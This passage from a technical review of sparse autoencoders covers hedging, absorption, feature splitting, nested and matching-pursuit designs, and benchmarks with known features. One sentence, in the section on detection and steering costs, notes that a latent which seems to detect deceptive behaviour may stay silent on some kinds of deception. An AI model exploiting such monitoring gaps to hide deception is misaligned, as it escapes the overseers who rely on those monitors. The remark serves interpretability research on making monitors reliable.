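For language models, the researchers had to rely on indirect evidence. They trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, and tested how well small sets of latents detected labelled concepts in more than 100 tasks. Performance peaked at an L0 of about 200 in both models, and the similarity between decoder directions, a diagnostic that needs no labels, suggested a similar L0. Most of the publicly available autoencoders they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

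A peak in probing performance does not prove that an average activation contains 200 features, and there may be no single best L0. At an L0 of 750, the activations' projections onto the decoder directions suggested that some latents had become cleaner while others mixed more features. After training, a BatchTopK autoencoder applies one threshold to all its latents, which can be too high for some and too low for others. JumpReLU autoencoders, which have a separate threshold for each latent, did much better than BatchTopK autoencoders in the probing tests at high L0.

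If most autoencoders do have too low an L0, this could help explain why steering with their latents often works poorly. Adding a mixed latent's direction to an activation changes several features at once. Negative parts are a particular concern because the reverse of a feature direction may not represent anything. For example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect that a latent for French poetry could contain a negative part of a "Harry Potter" feature simply because the two topics rarely occur together. They did not test steering, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

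### Nested autoencoders

Making an autoencoder wider reduces hedging but makes absorption worse. In absorption, a general latent fails to fire where a more specific latent has taken over its direction. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed a design to prevent this, named after Russian nesting dolls. It arranges the latents in nested groups and requires each group to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it. Apart from a term that keeps latents from falling out of use, the loss is

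loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. For Gemma-2-2B, they used groups of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents.

Suppose the smallest group contains the punctuation latent but not the comma latent. That group would reconstruct commas badly if the punctuation latent did not fire at them. The design therefore encourages general latents to fire wherever their feature is present. With 40 latents active on average, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard BatchTopK autoencoder. The share of variance explained fell from 72% to 70%, and training took about 50% longer.

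The inner groups are likely to hedge more because each is a narrow autoencoder. For the smallest group, every feature represented by a later latent is missing. If that group contained only the punctuation latent, its loss term would be the same as the loss at the start of this section, which is lowest at 17 degrees. The larger groups have a comma latent and can represent both features correctly, so training has to compromise between their loss terms and the smallest group's.

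Chanin and colleagues argue that hedging and absorption can partly cancel. Hedging adds a positive part of the comma direction to the encoder of the punctuation latent. Absorption adds a negative part, which keeps the latent from firing at commas. Their balanced version gives each group's error a weight:

loss = Σₘ βₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Setting all weights to 1 gives the original nested autoencoder, while setting the weight to zero for every group except the largest gives a standard autoencoder.

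The first test of the idea used one general feature and three specific features that could occur only with it. The general feature was present in 25% of activations, and each specific feature was present in 15% of those. The inner group had one latent, which represented the general feature. When the inner group's error had a weight of zero, this latent showed absorption. When only the inner group's error shaped the latent, it showed hedging. At a weight of 0.25, the two effects almost cancelled and all the latents were nearly correct. The researchers started training from the correct solution, so the result shows that the balanced loss roughly preserves that solution, but not that training would find it from a random start.

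A single weight cannot balance features with different frequencies. When the three specific features occurred in 2%, 20% and 50% of the activations that contained the general feature, the best weight was about 0.17, but the general latent still contained some of the most common specific feature and showed slight absorption of the rarest. This fits the difference-in-means formula, in which the pull towards a specific feature equals its frequency among activations that contain the general one. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent, but did not try it.

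### Results of balancing in a language model

Chanin and colleagues then trained balanced autoencoders on Gemma-2-2b, with groups of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. The largest group had a weight of 1, and each smaller group's weight was a fixed multiple of the next larger group's. They trained ten autoencoders for each multiplier.

A multiplier of about 0.75, which gives the smallest group a weight of 0.32, did better than both the standard and the original nested design on three kinds of test:

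- detecting a concept with a single latent;
- removing one class of concept without affecting the others;
- keeping a general concept in one latent instead of splitting it.

Absorption also remained low. But higher multipliers did better on a test of removing a spurious correlation, such as the one between gender and profession. This test and the one for removing a class should measure similar things, and the researchers could not explain why the results differed.

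Bussmann and colleagues had earlier tried weighting each group in proportion to the number of latents it adds. With groups of 25%, 50% and 100% of the latents, for example, the two smaller groups each get half the weight of the largest. This improved the language model's predictions from reconstructed activations but worsened absorption and the removal of spurious correlations, so they recommended equal weights. The balancing argument predicts more absorption when the smaller groups have less weight. Neither the absorption test nor the spurious correlation test measures hedging directly, so the result does not show whether the lower weights reduced it.

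*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training also does not guarantee the same useful latents across training runs or sparsity levels.

### How far the results extend

Most of the experiments with known features used linear, orthogonal directions, but allowing some overlap made little difference. In *Sparse but Wrong*, the autoencoder still mixed five overlapping features according to the sign of their correlations, though with more noise.

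*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test with 16,384 overlapping features in 768 dimensions. Many of the features are correlated, and many can occur only when a more general one does. The recommended autoencoders have 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, as is probably also true of autoencoders trained on language models. The researchers used the F1 score to measure how well each latent detected its best-matching feature. This score combines the share of the latent's detections that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it finds.

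Nested autoencoders reached the highest score, about 0.88, despite reconstructing the activations poorly. Logistic probes trained with labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so linear probes could recover most of the information the autoencoders missed. When the researchers strengthened the correlations, the autoencoders explained more variance but their F1 scores fell slightly. Hedging would produce this combination, because stronger correlations make mixed latents more useful for reconstruction. But the gap between autoencoders and probes has several possible causes, including absorption as well as hedging.

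The evidence from language models is weaker. The hedging tests used autoencoders with at most 65,536 latents and language models with at most about two billion parameters, and Shi and colleagues list *Feature Hedging* as a preprint without peer review. Researchers do not know how many features a language model has or what its true L0 is, so they cannot calculate how far an autoencoder falls short of either.

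Latents are also harder to judge when true feature directions overlap, because a latent that resembles a correlated feature could then be correct. The hedging degree partly avoids this problem because it measures how a latent changes when more latents are added, but it does not show which direction is correct.

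## How hierarchies of features produce absorption, splitting and combined latents

Hedging weakens when an autoencoder has enough latents for all the features. A different distortion, called absorption, then appears if one feature (the child) occurs only when a more general feature (the parent) is also present. For example, every comma is a punctuation mark. The autoencoder is trained to use few latents at once, so the comma latent comes to include the punctuation direction, and the punctuation latent stops firing at commas. The same training pressure makes general latents split into more specific ones as an autoencoder gets wider, and can produce a single latent for "red triangle" instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle".

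### The saving from one latent instead of two

Suppose that the punctuation and comma features have orthogonal unit directions d₁ and d₂ and strength 1. If each has its own latent, a comma activates both at a value of 1, which adds 2 to the sparsity penalty (before multiplying by λ). A single latent along d₁ + d₂, scaled to length 1, reconstructs the same activation with a value of √2, or about 1.41. If 30% of activations contain only the punctuation feature and 10% contain both, using the combined latent for commas reduces the average penalty from 0.50 to 0.44. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so the total loss falls too.

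The punctuation latent must then be inactive at commas, or the reconstruction would contain d₁ twice. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect absorption and described its degree with a number δ from 0 (none) to 1 (full).

| Latent | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | d₁ − δd₂ | d₁ |
| Child | d₂ | d₂ + δd₁ |

At a comma, the parent latent has the value 1 − δ and the child latent has the value 1. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)d₁ + d₂ + δd₁ = d₁ + d₂ for every δ. The latent values sum to 2 − δ, so the penalty falls as absorption increases. In this proof, the child's decoder direction can grow longer than 1. If its length stays at 1, the sum is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily from 2 to √2 as δ goes from 0 to 1.

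Absorption reduces the sparsity penalty more when the child is stronger. For a parent of strength 1 and a child of strength b, merging reduces the penalty by 1 + b − √(1 + b²), which is 0.59 for b = 1 and 0.90 for b = 5. The second reduction is almost the parent latent's entire penalty. When b = 5, the merged direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.20 with the parent's, so the absorbed part is easy to overlook.

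Chanin and colleagues trained autoencoders with four latents on four orthogonal features. When the features were independent, the autoencoders learned all of them correctly. When one feature could occur only with another, they learned the absorbed solution for that pair and still learned the other two features correctly.

Absorption can also be partial. The merged latent combined the parent and child features in fixed proportions, so when the parent's strength varied, the parent latent supplied the rest of the parent feature. With both features at strength 1, the parent latent had a value of 0.22 instead of 1, and it switched off when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. A weaker form of absorption appeared even when the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, so absorption does not require a strict hierarchy.

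TopK autoencoders have no sparsity penalty to reduce, but absorption frees a latent for other uses. In another of these experiments, an activation contained 2.14 features on average, while the BatchTopK autoencoder could use only 2 latents. Absorption lowers the average number of latents needed to 1.90, and the autoencoder learned the solution with absorption.

### How absorption differs from hedging

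In their paper on hedging, Chanin and colleagues contrast the two effects along the lines of this table.

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Reconstruction error | Pressure for sparsity |
| Latents | One feature has none | Both features have one |
| Relation between the features | Any correlation | One occurs only, or almost only, with the other |
| Parent latent | Encoder and decoder both gain part of the child | Encoder gains a negative part of the child, decoder stays correct |
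| Greater width | Reduces it | Increases it |

Extra latents are therefore a remedy only for hedging. Reducing absorption takes less pressure for sparsity or a nested autoencoder.

### The first-letter experiments

Spelling provides a hierarchy with known labels, since the word "short" always starts with S. Chanin and colleagues gave the language model Gemma-2-2B prompts that listed a few words with their first letters, then asked for the first letter of another word. They recorded the activations at that word and trained a logistic probe for each letter on 80% of the words, keeping the rest for testing. They then compared the probes with sparse autoencoders from the public Gemma Scope collection, using widths of about 16,000 and 65,000. For each letter, they chose the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

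No autoencoder matched the probes' F1 score. At low L0, the letter latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words. At high L0, they missed fewer words but fired on more wrong ones.

One autoencoder at layer 3 had a latent that detected words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for variants of the word "short" fired instead. That latent's cosine similarity with the S probe was 0.12, about a fifth of the main S latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating it reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than ablating any other latent. With the probe's direction removed from the latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the model used the S component inside the "short" latent.

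To count such cases, the researchers used a four-step test for each letter:

1. Find the latents that detect the letter, adding another as long as it raises the F1 of a sparse probe by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the full probe classifies correctly but on which all these latents are silent.
3. Estimate the effect of ablating each latent on these words.
4. Count a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1 logit.

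The absorption rate is the number of absorption cases divided by the number of words that the probe correctly assigns to the letter. Every autoencoder tested showed absorption, including those trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma Scope, the rate was higher in wider and sparser autoencoders and had no clear relation to the layer.

The test probably underestimates absorption because it misses cases where the parent latent fires weakly or where several latents share the parent's direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then, attention has copied the first letter to the end of the prompt, so ablating latents at the word itself has little effect.

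### Later measurements

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) extended the test to cover partial absorption, absorption by several latents, and all layers. They applied it to more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. As width increased from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption worsened for every design, though only slightly for the nested one. A higher L0 reduced absorption. Results for Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, followed a different pattern, which they attribute to its weaker representation of concepts such as spelling.

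Individual absorption scores are imprecise. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports scores of 36.3 and 33.1 for autoencoders at two layers of Gemma-2-2B, each plus or minus about 20. The alternative design it favours scored 28.6 and 25.0, so the differences are smaller than the spreads. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited other scores from the same collection of tests but left out absorption because it diagnoses one specific failure. Recent work such as *Tree SAE* (2026) still measures absorption with first letters, so most absorption scores cover only one kind of hierarchy.

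### Splitting as width grows

If the comma, the full stop and every other punctuation mark have their own latents, each can include the punctuation direction, and the general latent disappears. This is called feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known case in which a latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) became three latents in a larger autoencoder, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

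Some splits do little harm because a researcher can easily find both latents and use them together. For example, one Gemma Scope autoencoder has separate latents for capital and lower-case L. Adding the second latent to a sparse probe raised its F1 by about 0.08, while each later one added less than 0.01. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent remains but fails to fire on some examples. Bussmann and colleagues found a latent in an autoencoder with 300 latents that fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent.

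Leask and colleagues moved latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones to see what the extra latents represent. Some improved the reconstruction, so they carried information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. Others made it worse until the researchers removed similar latents already there, because the same information was now present twice. According to Bussmann and colleagues, only about a third of the latents were new in this sense when the width doubled.

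The training loss explains why so many latents result from splitting. With orthogonal features of strength 1 and λ = 0.1, a latent for a missing feature lowers the loss by 0.90 each time the feature occurs. A latent that merges two features already in the dictionary lowers it by only 0.056 each time both occur. Merging therefore lowers the total loss more if the pair is more than 16 times as common as the missing feature. As width grows, the features still missing become rarer, so the benefit of merging increases relative to that of adding a missing feature.

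### Combined latents

An autoencoder can also merge features that don't form a hierarchy. Leask and colleagues use the example of three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one is active at a time, which again lowers the penalty from 2 to √2. The penalty falls even if colour and shape are independent, but correlation determines which combinations are common enough to be worth a latent.

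Leask and colleagues looked for combined latents by training a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. It decomposed a latent for "Einstein" into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. These components often resembled latents from smaller autoencoders. But the second autoencoder is also trained to produce sparse descriptions, so its components are not necessarily the network's own features.

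Whether a combined latent is a mistake depends partly on the data. Suppose that every input is either red or blue and either a triangle or a square, and that a network stores red and blue as opposite directions on one axis of a plane and triangle and square as opposite directions on the other. If the two features in each input are equally strong, the activations lie only on the two diagonals. In small experiments of this kind, autoencoders mostly learned the diagonals, which correspond to combinations such as "red triangle". Features along the diagonals would produce exactly the same data, so no method could recover the original axes from these activations alone.

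It does not hold if the strengths vary independently, for example uniformly between 0 and 1. The activations then fill a square, and their variance is the same in every direction. Independent component analysis could still find the axes because the two coordinates are independent and not Gaussian. But the sparsity penalty favours the diagonals, because the latent values add up to 0.94 on average along them, compared with 1 along the axes. Autoencoders in these experiments learned combinations even more consistently than before. Penalising similar decoder directions did not help, which makes sense because both solutions consist of two opposite pairs at right angles.

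Inputs that contain only one of the features, such as a colour without a shape, favour latents that lie along the axes. With four latents, this solution has a lower penalty than learning combinations once such inputs make up more than about 22% of the data. Some autoencoders still learned combinations when the share was 75%, probably because training had not reached the best solution. An autoencoder with spare latents can also learn the separate features and add latents for their common combinations.

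### Why the objective breaks up hierarchies

Dorrell's condition for an optimal dictionary rules out a parent latent and a child latent that follow their features exactly. The condition limits how much two latents can overlap, based on the values each takes while the other is off. A labrador is always a dog, so the "labrador" latent is always zero while the "dog" latent is off. The condition then holds only if the two latents' directions are identical.

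Splitting and absorption both satisfy the condition by making the latents mutually exclusive. In Dorrell's account, absorption is a form of splitting in which the general latent comes to mean "none of the other subtypes". If the dictionary has no latent for the child feature, the parent latent mixes in part of the child feature, which is called hedging.

With unlimited latents, splitting continues past the network's own features until every direction from the offset to an activation in the data has its own latent, except for activations too close to the offset to be worth representing. This is because whenever an activation uses two latents with different directions, a single latent pointing from the offset to that activation would give the same reconstruction at a lower penalty.

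The dictionary would split "dog" even if the network stored one clean direction for it, so a split is not evidence that the network lacks the general feature or treats the subtypes separately. Evidence for the general feature has to come from outside the dictionary, as when a probe and an ablation revealed the S direction in "short". Dorrell's result assumes ideal latent values and a penalty on their sum, so an ordinary encoder or incomplete training can leave parent and child latents active together. *C²R* (2026) also attributes the problem to the objective, which measures sparsity separately for each activation and does not require latents to behave consistently across activations.

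A strong sparsity penalty can have the opposite result and eliminate the child latents. *HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for this case, in which a shared "fruit" direction replaces separate latents for apples, bananas and pears. Suppose k children are present, each adds a distinct part of size α, and each active latent adds a penalty of λ. The loss is kα² + λ with only the parent and kλ with separate latents. Using only the parent therefore gives a lower loss when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1), the boundary that *HiPACE* derives.

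### Costs for detection and steering

Researchers name a latent by looking at the texts on which it is most active, but they cannot detect absorption this way because the gaps are in texts where the latent is inactive. The S latent seems to work correctly when inspected like this, and only a test on labelled words shows that it misses "short". Chanin and colleagues point out that this matters most for monitoring, for instance if a latent that seems to detect deceptive behaviour is inactive on some kinds of deception. Descriptions of how a model computes something may also need many more latents than expected.

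Intervening on an absorbed latent changes either more or less than the latent's name suggests. Ablating the "short" latent also removed the evidence that the word starts with S. Ablating the S latent would leave that evidence in place, since the S latent does not activate on "short". Steering with an absorbed comma latent adds the punctuation direction as well. The addition does little harm on text without punctuation, where a real comma would add both, but at a full stop it doubles the punctuation feature. With combined latents, a researcher who wants to remove "red" has to find every latent that includes it.

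Chanin and colleagues also tried to change the letter that the model reports. They set the latent for the true first letter to zero and gave the latent for a random new letter its usual value. With the best autoencoders at layers 7 to 9, the edits had a substantial effect on average, but they worked completely on some words and not at all on others. They worked better in autoencoders with 16,000 latents than in those with 65,000. Absorption would explain both results, but the researchers did not check whether the unaffected words were the absorbed ones.

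## Decomposition methods built for correlated features, and how they compare

Absorption and hedging result from the loss that a standard autoencoder minimises, so more data or longer training does not remove them. Nested autoencoders, including the balanced version, change which groups of latents must reconstruct an activation. Other methods change the encoder, the training data, the scale of the activations or the directions latents may take. Each replaces an assumption of the standard design with a new one, and helps only if the new assumption fits the network better.

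| Method | Standard assumption | New assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit | One encoding step can find all the active latents | Features that occur together are nearly orthogonal |
| Training on differences | Few features are present in each activation | Few features change between two activations, in varied combinations |
| Feature anchoring | Training can find every direction without help | The researcher already knows some directions |
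| Overlap penalty | Latents may have similar directions | The true directions hardly overlap |
| Reweighted error | Errors in every direction matter equally | The researcher knows which directions deserve more weight |
| Whitening | The original scale of the activations suits training | The features are uncorrelated |

### Choosing latents one at a time

An ordinary encoder computes all the latent values in one step, which causes false readings when directions overlap. In the earlier example, the cat direction is (1, 0) and the happy direction is (0.6, 0.8). If only the cat feature is present, at strength 1, an encoder that projects onto each direction still gives the happy latent a value of 0.6. A threshold can remove this false reading, but it also removes weak occurrences of the happy feature.

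Matching pursuit, a signal-processing algorithm from 1993, avoids this by choosing latents one at a time. Costa, Fel and colleagues built an autoencoder around it in two papers from 2025, *From Flat to Hierarchical* and *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. Its encoder works as follows:

1. Subtract the learned offset from the activation. The result is the first residual, the part still to be explained.
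2. Find the latent whose direction has the largest dot product with the residual.
3. Use this dot product as the latent's value, and subtract the value times the direction from the residual.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new residual, either a fixed number of times or until the residual is small.

In the example, the first step subtracts the whole activation, so the happy latent correctly stays at zero. Each step reduces the squared length of the residual by the square of the new value. Adding steps therefore never increases the error, and a researcher can change the number of active latents after training. TopK autoencoders, in contrast, often reconstruct worse when they use more latents than in training.

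The method is less accurate when overlapping features occur together. If the cat feature has strength 1 and the happy feature 0.5, the activation is (1.3, 0.4). Matching pursuit first selects the cat latent and gives it a value of 1.3, because the projection onto the cat direction includes part of the happy feature. It then gives the happy latent only 0.32. Orthogonal matching pursuit, which recalculates all the selected latents' values after each step, would return the correct 1 and 0.5.

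Matching pursuit thus tolerates large overlaps between features that are alternatives to each other, but not between features that combine. Costa and colleagues cite a similar theoretical result, that the algorithm recovers the active directions if large overlaps occur only within small groups. They expect this pattern in hierarchies, where "labrador" and "poodle" may have similar directions while both are orthogonal to "dog".

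### Evidence for matching pursuit

*From Flat to Hierarchical* tests the method on an artificial hierarchy of 20 features in 20 dimensions. Each activation contains exactly one of 11 top-level features. Three of these have three children each, and each child appears in 20% of the activations that contain its parent. An activation contains 1.36 features on average, with strengths of about 1.5. Only features with the same parent overlap. The paper calls this "correlation", although these features never appear in the same activation.

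At overlaps of 0 and 0.3, matching pursuit recovered every direction and coefficient. Standard and BatchTopK autoencoders showed absorption. Nested autoencoders sometimes avoided it, but they gave siblings negative overlaps that the true features did not have. At an overlap of 0.6, matching pursuit recovered the hierarchy but only some of the overlaps. At 0.9, all the designs did badly.

The true dictionary suits a greedy encoder because the parent and child directions are orthogonal, and two steps reconstruct them exactly. A latent that merges them leaves a remainder whenever their strengths differ. The stopping rule probably also helped, because matching pursuit could continue until the residual was shorter than 0.05. The other autoencoders had to match an average of 1.36 active latents, which maintained the sparsity pressure that produces absorption. The experiment does not separate the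 effect of the encoder from that of the stopping rule.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Costa and colleagues trained several designs with 1,000 latents and about ten active at a time. Matching pursuit reconstructed the images best. It tended to select latents that looked like whole digits first, then latents that looked like pen strokes to correct them. The latents in its dictionary overlapped more than those in the other designs' dictionaries, but the latents it selected for the same image overlapped less. The same was true of its dictionaries for several image models.

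In models that process both images and captions, most designs learned separate latents for each, whereas matching pursuit learned many that responded to both. Nobody knows the true features of these models, so better reconstruction and shared latents do not prove that the learned directions are correct. *From Flat to Hierarchical* warns that matching pursuit may suit flat or entangled features poorly, and does not present it as a superior autoencoder.

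### Training on differences

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, train an autoencoder on the difference between two activations. In the mixture model without noise, this difference is

x′ − x = D(c′ − c)

so whatever the two texts share cancels, as with counterfactual pairs. Here, however, the researcher doesn't need to know which features differ.

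If the two texts are independent samples, the covariance of c′ − c is twice that of c, so the differences are as strongly correlated as the coefficients themselves. The method can still identify the directions because correlated features sometimes change separately.

Suppose French and accented letters both change in 80% of pairs, only French changes in 10%, and only accented letters change in 10%. With latents along d₁ and d₂, a pair needs 1.8 active latents on average. Latents along d₁ and d₁ + d₂ can also reconstruct every difference, but a change in accented letters alone then needs both latents, one to add d₁ + d₂ and the other to subtract d₁, which raises the average to 1.9. If both latents are mixtures, every pair needs two. An autoencoder that must reconstruct every difference with at most 1.8 active latents on average must therefore learn the true directions.

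This argument fails if features that change together always change by the same amount. The single latent d₁ + d₂ could then represent the changes in 80% of the pairs, and the average would fall to 1.1, below that of the correct dictionary. Joshi and colleagues therefore require the sizes of the changes to vary continuously. They also require that, for any two features, some pairs change the first without the second and others change the second without the first. They prove that, under these and two other conditions, the best solution recovers the directions up to order and scale. The features may be statistically dependent, and each pair may change all but one of them.

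One of the further conditions is that the directions of all features that ever change must be linearly independent, so there can be no more of these features than dimensions. This is hard to meet in a language model. Randomly paired sentences from a large corpus could easily break the condition, so researchers need pairs that differ in a limited range of ways. The proof also limits the number of active latents, while training limits the sum of their absolute values, which can favour merged latents, as in absorption. In the tests by Mueller and colleagues, steering with the latents of such an autoencoder still changed several concepts at once.

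### Anchoring latents and penalising overlap

A researcher who already knows some feature directions can fix them in the dictionary. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) propose this in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* and call it feature anchoring. They argue that reconstruction error alone does not determine the dictionary. For features so rare that they almost always occur alone, the error is zero whenever the autoencoder reconstructs each feature correctly by itself. If there are more latents than features, many dictionaries do this, including some that contain none of the true directions.

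Training can also stop at a poor solution. In one of their examples, two orthogonal features share a latent that reconstructs each as the average of the two, while a second latent never fires. The error is large, but small changes to the encoder alone or the decoder alone do not reduce it. Fixing one latent to a known direction rules out such solutions. Tang and colleagues report that this anchoring substantially improved recovery on both artificial data and real activations.

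Their theory assumes independent features, so it does not prove that anchoring helps when features fire together. In the earlier example with a single latent, fixing it to the punctuation direction would prevent hedging but increase reconstruction error. Any error in the estimate used to set an anchor also carries over to the anchor. If a researcher anchors a French latent to a difference in means that is 31 degrees off because of accented letters, training cannot correct it. A joint regression on both labels would provide a better anchor.

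Penalising similar decoder directions doesn't require knowing any true directions in advance, but it assumes that the true directions hardly overlap. Even when they are orthogonal, an autoencoder trained with the penalty may not recover them. In the earlier example, 40% of activations contain only d₁, 40% contain d₁ + d₂, and the autoencoder can use one latent at a time. A merged latent along d₁ + d₂ gave the lowest error there. A strong penalty excludes this latent because it overlaps with d₁. The best orthogonal dictionary then has latents that are each 32 degrees from a true direction, and its error of 0.15 is still lower than the correct dictionary's 0.4. The penalty changes which directions the autoencoder learns, but the autoencoder still has too few active latents to represent the activations correctly.

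If the true directions overlap, the penalty also pushes correct latents apart. Nelson and colleagues limited this problem by penalising only latents likely to be active together, but their results on real activations were mixed.

### Whitening and reweighting

Whitening rescales the activations before training so that they vary equally in every direction. Its effect on the features is easiest to see when there are as many features as dimensions and no noise. Whitening multiplies the centred activation by Cov(x)^(−1/2), so each feature direction becomes a column of Cov(x)^(−1/2)D. The dot products between the new directions are

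Dᵀ Cov(x)⁻¹ D = Dᵀ (D Cov(c) Dᵀ)⁻¹ D = Cov(c)⁻¹

The result does not depend on the original overlaps. Uncorrelated features become orthogonal however much they overlapped before, which makes them easier for an ordinary encoder to separate. But whitening introduces a new overlap wherever features are correlated. For example, two orthogonal features with a correlation of 0.6 end up with an overlap of −0.6. When there are more features than dimensions, whitening cannot make all of them orthogonal, even if they are uncorrelated.

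Reweighting leaves the activations unchanged and multiplies the reconstruction error by a chosen matrix, so errors in some directions count more. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) compares reweighting and rescaling near a network's readout, the linear map that turns the last activation into logits. A readout amplifies some directions more than others. If it multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, equal activation errors in the two directions contribute to the squared logit error in a ratio of 10,000 to 1. An autoencoder trained on the logits then concentrates on the first direction. Xiao and Wilson removed these unequal factors without discarding any information that affects the logits.

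In their main test, they generated data from 16 random directions in eight dimensions, with two active at a time. They kept the readout's largest scaling factor at 100 times its smallest and varied only whether the features were sparse combinations of directions before or after that scaling. They scored recovery as the average cosine similarity between matched learned and true directions.

| Where the sparse features were defined | Trained with scaling removed | Trained on logits |
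|---|---|---|
| Before the scaling | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| After the scaling | 0.48 | 0.84 |

Removing the scaling helped only when it restored the space in which the features were defined, so a high ratio between scaling factors is not by itself a reason to rescale. In a larger run of the first case, recovery from the logits fell from 0.91 with equal factors to 0.51 at a ratio of 100, while removing the scaling kept it at 0.91.

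Reweighting the error recovered only part of the loss. In another run of the first case, recovery was 0.48 without correction, 0.63 when the researchers reweighted only the error, and 0.82 when they also corrected the encoder's input and output. With reweighting alone, the encoder still has to extract the features from badly scaled data.

Before training the autoencoders, Xiao and Wilson also predicted from the training data whether removing the scaling would help, and they were right in all 36 comparisons. Whitening identified the active features better than their own method in 34 of the 36, although it reconstructed language-model activations worse in several tests. They cite Saraswatula and Klindt (2025), who found a similar trade-off in which whitening made latents more interpretable but affected reconstruction. The tests varied the overlap between directions and the number of active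 features, but not which features fired together, so they do not show how whitening handles co-firing.

### A benchmark with known features

Most of these methods were tested on small artificial datasets, each designed for one problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to compare designs on larger data that combine several problems. Its activations have 768 dimensions and contain an average of 34 of the 16,384 features. Each feature's largest overlap with any other feature averages about 0.15.

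To generate correlated firing, the benchmark draws one number per feature for each activation from a correlated Gaussian distribution. A feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold, which is higher for rarer features. This method, called a Gaussian copula, lets the researchers set firing frequencies and correlations separately. To avoid storing a correlation for each of the 134 million feature pairs, the benchmark derives them all from 25 shared random factors.

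The benchmark then arranges 10,880 of the features into 128 trees. Each feature has up to four children, and the lowest level is three steps below the top. A child can fire only when its parent fires, and siblings never fire together. A child's activation is also stronger when its parent's is stronger.

Apart from the hierarchy, the correlations are weak. The recipe gives two features' Gaussian numbers a typical correlation of about 0.05, positive or negative. For two features that each fire in 5% of activations, a correlation of 0.05 raises the share in which both fire from 0.25% to about 0.31%. The dependence was far stronger in the French and accented-letter example, where the share was 8% instead of 1%.

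Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs with 4,096 latents on 200 million activations each. They used L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds for each value.

They scored recovery with an MCC that compares directions. It pairs each latent with a different true feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then averages the absolute cosine similarities of the pairs. The MCC that Mueller and colleagues used compares activations with labels, so the two scores are not interchangeable. Latents with random directions would score about 0.15 on this benchmark instead of zero, because each would resemble one of the 16,384 features by chance.

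Nested autoencoders had the best F1 and MCC despite their poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. BatchTopK and JumpReLU were in between and performed almost identically. In general, a higher L0 made latents miss fewer occurrences of their features but also fire more often by mistake, as in the first-letter experiments.

Stronger random correlations raised explained variance except in the nested design, an exception that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute to latents that had stopped firing. F1 fell only slightly, and the effect on MCC was mixed. These small changes don't show that co-firing is harmless, because the generator shrinks any correlations that would be too strong for its method, which keeps the typical value below about 0.1 even at the highest setting. The researchers also suspect that overlap and the hierarchy, itself an extreme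 kind of correlation, hid the effect.

### Why the results for matching pursuit disagree

Matching pursuit recovered an artificial hierarchy perfectly in one study, but in the other it did poorly on a benchmark with a hierarchy. To investigate, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Fewer dimensions mean larger overlaps. As the overlaps grew, matching pursuit explained more of the variance, even though its MCC and F1 fell. The other designs explained less. They conclude that matching pursuit uses accidental overlaps to reduce the error without learning the true features.

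A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the residual is pure noise and the dictionary has 4,096 random directions. One of them will partly align with the residual by chance, and subtracting the residual's component along it removes about 0.9% of the squared length in 1,536 dimensions, 1.7% in 768 and 5% in 256. A greedy encoder finds such a direction at every step. Random directions overlap more in fewer dimensions, which makes it easier to reduce the error with latents for features that are not there.

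The two datasets differ in several ways that could explain the results.

| | Small hierarchy | SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Features and dimensions | 20 in 20 | 16,384 in 768 |
| Features per activation | 1.36 | 34 |
| Overlap between features that occur together | None | Small and random |
| Latents | Enough for every feature | One for every four features |
| When encoding stops | When the residual is small | After a fixed number of steps |

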